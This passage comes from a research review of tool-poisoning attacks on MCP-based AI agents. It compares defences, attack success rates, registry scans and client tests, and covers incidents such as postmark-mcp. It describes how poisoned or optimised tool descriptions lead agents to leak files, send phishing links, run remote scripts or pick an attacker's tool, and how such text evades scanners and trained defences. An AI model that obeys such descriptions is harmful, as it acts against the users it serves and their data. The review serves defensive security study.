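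Most of the protection seems to come from the check. On GPT-4o, the check alone allowed 2.1% of attacks, the same rate as the full system. But the agent completed only 55.7% of ordinary tasks with the check alone, compared with 72.2% when Tool-Guard also separated the tools. The separation may also be weaker than the design suggests, because the published planning prompt shows the model both lists at once and tells it not to mix them, so the model would still see the poisoned description.

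The developers also tested Tool-Guard against two automated methods that rewrote the poisoned descriptions with full knowledge of the defence. This test is the closest to advanced tool poisoning. The more effective method succeeded on 15.5% of tasks against an undefended GPT-4o-mini and on 2.1% (two tasks) against Tool-Guard.

A much simpler defence hides every tool that seems irrelevant to the user's task. In the same study, this reduced attack success on GPT-4o from 42.3% to 10.3% and used fewer tokens than running the agent without a defence. But the agent completed only 69.1% of ordinary tasks, down from 78.4%, presumably because the filter sometimes hid a tool the agent needed.

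### When the agent chooses the poisoned tool

Tool-Guard offers little protection if the agent picks the attacker's own tool. Its developers state that the checks never read poisoned descriptions, but their published prompt for checking relevance includes the chosen tool's description, which in this case is the attacker's text.

Even a check that ignored the text would normally approve the call. An attacker's weather tool is relevant to a question about rain in Lisbon, and the argument "Lisbon" comes directly from the user. Tool-Guard checks whether a call is reasonable, but not whether another tool would have been better. MindGuard, the detector based on attention weights, has a similar limitation.

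One stress test came closer to this case. The developers poisoned four important, frequently used tools and added a poisoned lookalike of the tool that the attacker wanted to misuse. Attack success on GPT-4o-mini rose to 19.6% without a defence and stayed in the low single digits with Tool-Guard. But the study counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, such as sending the attacker money, so the test doesn't show whether Tool-Guard stops an agent from choosing the lookalike.

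### Freezing the approved text

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that suppliers sign their tool definitions. The supplier signs with a secret key, and the client uses the matching public key to confirm who signed the definition and that nobody has altered it since. As in Invariant Labs' proposal, the client also stores a fingerprint of the approved version and asks the user to approve it again if anything changes, which would stop a rug pull.

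An attacker can sign an optimised description with their own key, and ETDI will then protect that text from alteration. Bhatt and colleagues say that ETDI counters tool poisoning, by which they mean a tool impersonating someone else's.

ETDI can also miss changes in what a tool does. The signed definition may include a fingerprint of the server's interface, meaning the calls it accepts and the answers it returns. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool that later starts to search the user's documents. It could do this without changing the interface, so the fingerprint would stay the same.

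Bhatt and colleagues published a sample implementation but no attack experiments. They expect the defence to require key management, slow down calls and increase the number of approval requests users receive. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) adds an expiry check and a tamper-evident log of accepted calls, and reports a low overhead. The log could help investigators reconstruct an attack, but it wouldn't prevent a first one.

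Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, measured signing as one layer of a larger defence. In the revised paper, they tested GPT-5.3 and two other models with six office tools of their own. The poisoned descriptions contained subtle additions in plain language, such as encouragement to include extra details about the user.

| Defence | Unsafe calls | Harmless calls blocked | Average time |
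|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 7% | 4.79 s |
| Permission rules | 31% | 12% | 4.95 s |
| Signed definitions | 29% | 9% | 5.12 s |
| Fixed rules that block risky patterns | 27% | 14% | 5.51 s |
| A language model that vets the text | 22% | 19% | 5.91 s |
| Signing, fixed rules and vetting together | 15% | 22% | 6.53 s |

Signing helped only a little, which makes sense because rug pulls were only one of the three attacks tested. The largest single improvement came from the language model that vets descriptions, which means that much of this defence depends on recognising the text.

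The full defence also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, from 93.5% to 78.4%. In that comparison, task success and the false-alarm rate add up to 100% for every defence. The lost tasks therefore seem to be the harmless calls that the defence blocked, which the false-alarm rate already counts.

### Training models to ignore commands

Developers can also train a model to disregard instructions in outside text. StruQ divides the input into a trusted prompt and untrusted data, and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one that ignores a planted command over the one that obeys it. This reduces the success rate of ordinary prompt injection to nearly zero.

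Both defences failed against ToolHijacker. Shi and colleagues, who invented the attack, tested them on 700 queries from each of their tool collections. The table shows how often the trained models chose the attacker's tool.

| Defence | Collection | Gradient-free attack | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | MetaTool | 99.71% | 98.29% |
| StruQ | ToolBench | 92.71% | 95.14% |
| SecAlign | MetaTool | 96.71% | 88.71% |
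| SecAlign | ToolBench | 90.43% | 87.43% |

The rates on ToolBench were lower partly because the retriever sometimes left the attacker's tool off the shortlist. When the gradient-free version reached the shortlist, the StruQ model chose it about 97% of the time.

These methods train a model to refuse a change of task. An instruction on a web page to stop summarising and send an email plainly changes the task. But when the task is to choose a tool, a sentence that recommends one appears to help. Even an outright instruction to pick a particular tool, as in ToolHijacker's descriptions, only suggests how to complete the task the developer set.

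Such training has even less to act on in TSA's descriptions, because they contain no commands. The model also can't disregard the descriptions as mere data, because they are its only information about what the tools do. It would have to know which claims are false, and it can't tell that from the text alone. TSA's success on GPT-5 suggests that newer training hasn't solved the problem.

The definitions often sit in the system prompt, which makes matters worse because models learn to trust that part of the input most.

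Training has also fallen short against attacks meant to change a call's arguments. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai and colleagues report that their rewritten tool descriptions got past two existing prompt-injection defences. The descriptions also outperformed other attacks against a defence trained on examples of Dai and colleagues' own attack.

### Limiting the damage

Developers can also assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and have the application limit the model's actions. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that the host application is the last place where software can stop an action before it has irreversible effects. But they found that existing defences concentrate on tools and leave the host comparatively unprotected.

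Bhatt and colleagues suggest a separate program that approves or denies every tool call. It would receive the name of the tool, the intended action, the file or address involved, and details such as the time and purpose of the request. An administrator could then allow a tool to read files in one project folder and nowhere else. Such rules take expertise to write, and they work only if every call goes through the program.

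Permission rules can block a harmful action, but they don't make the agent choose the right one. In Invariant Labs' email demonstration, a rule that allowed messages only to the user's contacts would have stopped the email to the attacker, but the intended recipient still wouldn't have received it. Rules also can't help when both options are permitted, as when an agent picks an overpriced search service over an equally good, cheaper one.

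An attacker may also be able to influence the rules. Tool-Guard's developers tested Progent, a system that controls an agent's privileges, against tool descriptions written to mislead the component that generates its rules. On GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success only from 32.0% to 19.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.2% to 43.3%. Rules that a person writes in advance, without relying on tool descriptions, would avoid this weakness.

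Applications can also ask the user to confirm risky actions. Jamshidi and colleagues warn of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests approve them without reading. A dialog that shows the full recipient, file or amount gives the user something to check. Showing the tool's description helps little, given the results of Dai and colleagues' user study.

### Is there really no known defence?

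Tool-Guard stopped nearly all attacks that make an agent misuse another tool, including most of those with optimised wording, and a strict permission rule works however persuasive the description is. Adversa AI's claim that no defence exists is therefore wrong for these attacks. Attacks are hardest to stop when the attacker wants something close to what the user wants. Tool-Guard's developers attribute its remaining failures on GPT-4o to such tasks, for example sending a colleague a summary of an article from a work channel.

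When the agent calls the right tool with the wrong arguments, a defence needs a way to determine the right ones. A program can compare the recipient in the call with one the user has named, but it may have nothing to compare if the user asks for "the latest report" and leaves the agent to find the file. Tool-Guard's check of arguments also had an easy test. The check is instructed to flag only clear signs of an attack, and the attacker's account number in the published example contains the word "evil".

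The claim was closest to the truth for attacks that make the agent choose one tool over similar ones. TrustDesc defends against these, but it appeared six months after Adversa AI's list and works only when the tool's code is available and trustworthy. An organisation can also approve a single tool for each job, so that the agent has no choice to make, but this makes the initial approval more important. None of these trials demonstrates a way to make the agent choose on merit in an open marketplace of remote tools.

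## What has been seen in deployed systems

Researchers staged all the attacks described so far. The evidence from outside the laboratory comes from scans of public registries, tests of real products and reports of incidents. Almost all of it concerns plain-language tool poisoning. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a case of an attacker using an optimised tool description against real users.

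### Registry scans

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers for *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, but they checked only 73 of them for tool poisoning with mcp-scan, a scanner made for MCP, as Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentBound*. They reported tool poisoning in 5.5%, which corresponds to four of the 73 servers. Even if all four alerts were correct, the true share could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 13%.

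This method would probably have missed adversarial wording. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), mcp-scan caught only 4 of 120 deliberately malicious servers. Dai and colleagues found that Invariant Labs' scanner missed nearly all the optimised descriptions they tried.

Larger scans have found much less plain-language poisoning. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole official MCP registry in August 2026, which listed 21,643 servers, and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. A scanner searched their tool definitions for four kinds of text, such as orders to hide an action from the user or to read credential files, and found none. Kraishan puts the upper limit on the share of servers with such text at 0.027%.

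That limit is too low because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, and the rest counted as clean. For those 4,238 alone, the upper limit is about 0.09%, which is still very low. Kraishan acknowledges that the scanner would miss obfuscated instructions. It would also miss a description that merely praises its tool, because that would match none of the four patterns.

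Other scans also found that open commands are rare. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found suspicious tool metadata on 18 of about 31,000 servers drawn from four registries. In five of these cases, developers had apparently just mentioned other tools carelessly. In *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot*, Lusk (2026) checked 1,139 servers, reviewed seven alerts by hand, and confirmed no poisoning. Two of the alerts came from security tools that quoted the phrases they search for.

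There is some plain-language poisoning, though. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a scan of 475,865 tools by the security firm Island. One published package contained an instruction telling the model to keep a log secret from the user. The instruction would matter only if an agent chose the tool and obeyed it.

Scanner results need manual checking. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 servers and found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of them risky. Fewer than half of the alerts the researchers checked by hand were correct, and the scanners often disagreed with each other.

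None of these scans seems to have looked for optimised text. A perplexity check on the 69,027 tool definitions that Kraishan recovered would take little compute and should reveal gibberish like the function hijacking strings, but not optimised descriptions that read fluently.

### Seven applications under attack

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tried four plain-language attacks on the seven MCP clients they had examined for static validation:

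- **Reading files.** A tool for adding numbers asks the model to pass on the contents of private files, as in Invariant Labs' first demonstration.
- **Logging.** A tool claims priority over all others and records every tool call together with the user's request.
- **Phishing.** A tool for checking a bank balance makes the model show a link to the attacker's website, with the account number in the address.
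- **Remote script.** A tool for updating settings tells the model to download a program and run it.

| Client | Reading files | Logging | Phishing | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
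| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |

Five of the 28 attacks succeeded fully, four of them on Cursor. The researchers gave each combination a single rating, so the table doesn't show how often an attack would work if repeated. Some ratings also have little to do with security. The phishing attack failed on Gemini CLI and Claude Code because, according to Huang and colleagues, these programs run in a text terminal that can't show a disguised link. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when "explicitly instructed", so it is unclear how much the tool description contributed.

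Static validation made no obvious difference. Claude Desktop did no static validation, but it blocked three attacks because its model refused to carry them out. Cline did some validation and still ran the script. A model that refuses an open request for a private key may still fail to resist a description that contains no command, because there is no explicit request to refuse.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their test can't really separate the two effects. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Cursor used several models in its default setting, so Cursor's poor result could come partly from its models.

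### Newer models and plain commands

The MCPTox benchmark, from August 2025, provides an older baseline. Wang and colleagues took 353 tools from 45 real servers, added poisoned tools to create 1,312 test cases, and ran them on 20 models and settings. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 5.1% on Qwen3 14B with reasoning off to 72.8% on o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. In the basic set-up, attacks that changed the arguments of a legitimate call succeeded most often on 18 of the 20, with a success rate of 90.2% on o1-mini.

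Every poisoned description contained a plain instruction, so these rates don't measure the effect of adversarial text. The tools were real, but the researchers recorded only the calls that the models wrote.

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 45 plain-language scenarios on 18 models and let the tools run. They used 11 software frameworks for building agents, as well as OpenAI's API without a framework. They hid a secret in a shared folder and ran a web server to record whether it arrived. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs. The secret demonstrably reached the server in only 255 of the 2,113 successes, but in many others it couldn't have, because the attacker's tool was a dummy that recorded the call without sending anything.

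| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted these attacks far better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer large model did much worse than its predecessor. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 70.9% on MCPTox and 3.6% here, so the two tests evidently measure quite different things, and the difference between their results should not all be read as progress.

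The low rates on the best models are weak evidence of how those models handle adversarial text. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, and they note that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. TSA's descriptions contain no commands for a model to resist, and they worked well even on GPT-5. Recognising an attack isn't always enough either, since in four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it was looking at a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

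The software around the model gave little protection. In nine of the 12 set-ups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time, and none of the 12 checked tool descriptions. Two did better by accident, Pydantic AI (16.6%) because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, and AG2 (4.6%) because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. These results don't fit well with Huang and colleagues' conclusion about clients, although complete applications may add safeguards that a framework lacks.

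### Incidents

The clearest real incident involving an MCP server is postmark-mcp. Mitchell, citing Island, reports that this package imitated the brand of the email service Postmark and looked harmless for several versions before a later one copied users' emails to the attacker. The code itself stole the emails, so the attacker didn't need to mislead the model with a tool description.

Island also described a campaign it calls AgentBaiting, which involved around 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as "skills", which are add-ons for agents. The attackers used copied projects and convincing documentation to influence what agents and users found and installed. This is closer to an attack on tool selection, but Mitchell reports no evidence that anyone optimised the text against a model.

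The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that adversarial descriptions aren't in use, because few people would notice one. Suppose that 20 servers in a registry have optimised descriptions, and that a scanner has a 5% chance of flagging each. The chance that it flags none is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

so a clean result would hardly be surprising. For plain commands it would be. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios. If a scanner has the same 44% chance of flagging each of 20 plainly poisoned servers, it will almost certainly flag at least one.

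Victims are unlikely to report such an attack either, because if the attacker's tool works, the log contains only an ordinary call. Someone would have to repeat the request many times with a different description to find out that the wording had caused the agent to choose that tool. An honest competitor might notice a loss of traffic but could not trace it to a rival's wording.

The evidence can also disappear. The official registry doesn't store tool definitions, so you can't use it to check what a description said last month. Public code repositories often keep old versions, but a remote server may leave no record. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found that 41.6% of confirmed servers on the public internet vanished within three days.

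Attackers may also not have needed optimised adversarial text so far. Malicious code works regardless of how the model responds to the tool description, and a few sentences of plain English still often work on many models. Attackers would have more reason to optimise their text if most agents moved to models that reliably ignore plain commands.

### Chrome's guidance

In June 2026, Chrome (2026) published security advice for agents that use WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. Chrome warns of "malicious manifests", which are tool definitions with instructions hidden in the names, parameters or descriptions. The danger is greater in a browser because the agent may act in accounts the user is already logged in to. Chrome considers it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model.

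It recommends classifiers that scan tool descriptions before the agent uses any tool, and also several measures that don't depend on recognising an attack. An agent should deal only with websites relevant to the task and ask the user to confirm actions. A second "critic" model should compare the planned call with the user's request, typically without seeing the untrusted text. The critic's check resembles Tool-Guard's and probably has the same weakness when the agent picks the attacker's own tool.

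Under Chrome's guidance, developers should assume that a tool changes something, and so may need the user's confirmation, unless its description or a "read-only" label clearly states otherwise. The website writes both the description and the label, so a malicious site could describe a harmful tool as read-only and avoid the confirmation. An agent should accept such a label only from a site it already has reason to trust.

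Makers of agent software have been less willing to take responsibility. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports about tool poisoning and related weaknesses with four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit said they expect the host application to review tool calls. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on the information unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, treat MCP servers as already trusted by the user.

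### Conditions outside the laboratory

Real deployments differ from the experiments in ways that mostly make adversarial text harder to use, though not always.

The attacker usually can't see the system prompt or the other tools, and Mo and colleagues' attack became much weaker on some models without that information. A long tool list gives the model more tools to choose from and can disrupt a gradient-optimised string that the attacker prepared for a short list. If the application searches for relevant tools first, the description must also match the search well enough for the tool to be shortlisted.

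A model update can stop an attack from working without anyone noticing. Eight of the 18 model names in Shaikh and Montaruli's test carried no date, so the provider could later put a different version behind the same name. Such a change should weaken attack strings that depend on one model's exact weights more than it weakens readable text. An update can also help the attacker, as the results for Mistral's two large models suggest.

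MCP does not limit the length of tool descriptions. A limit would restrict the long, promotional descriptions that rewriting loops tend to produce, but it would do little against gradient-optimised strings. A function hijacking string of 60 tokens is only a few hundred characters long, which is shorter than many honest descriptions.

Open registries make it easy to publish a server and change it later. Of the servers with several versions in Kraishan's census, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or web address, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. MCP doesn't notify users of such a move. Most of these changes are probably routine, but the same freedom makes a rug pull easy. Popularity is a poor guide to safety, since a project's GitHub star count was almost unrelated to how many problems the scanner found.

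Attracting users is harder. About half of the servers Kraishan scanned had no stars, and the owner of an obscure server would see too few real requests to learn which wording works. The attacker would have to optimise on invented requests instead, as ToolHijacker does. Someone must also install the server or add it to a catalogue that agents search. Many users probably install only one tool for each job. In that case the attacker has to get a person, rather than a model, to choose the tool, and the model never has to choose between near-identical tools, which is the situation that produced the highest success rates.
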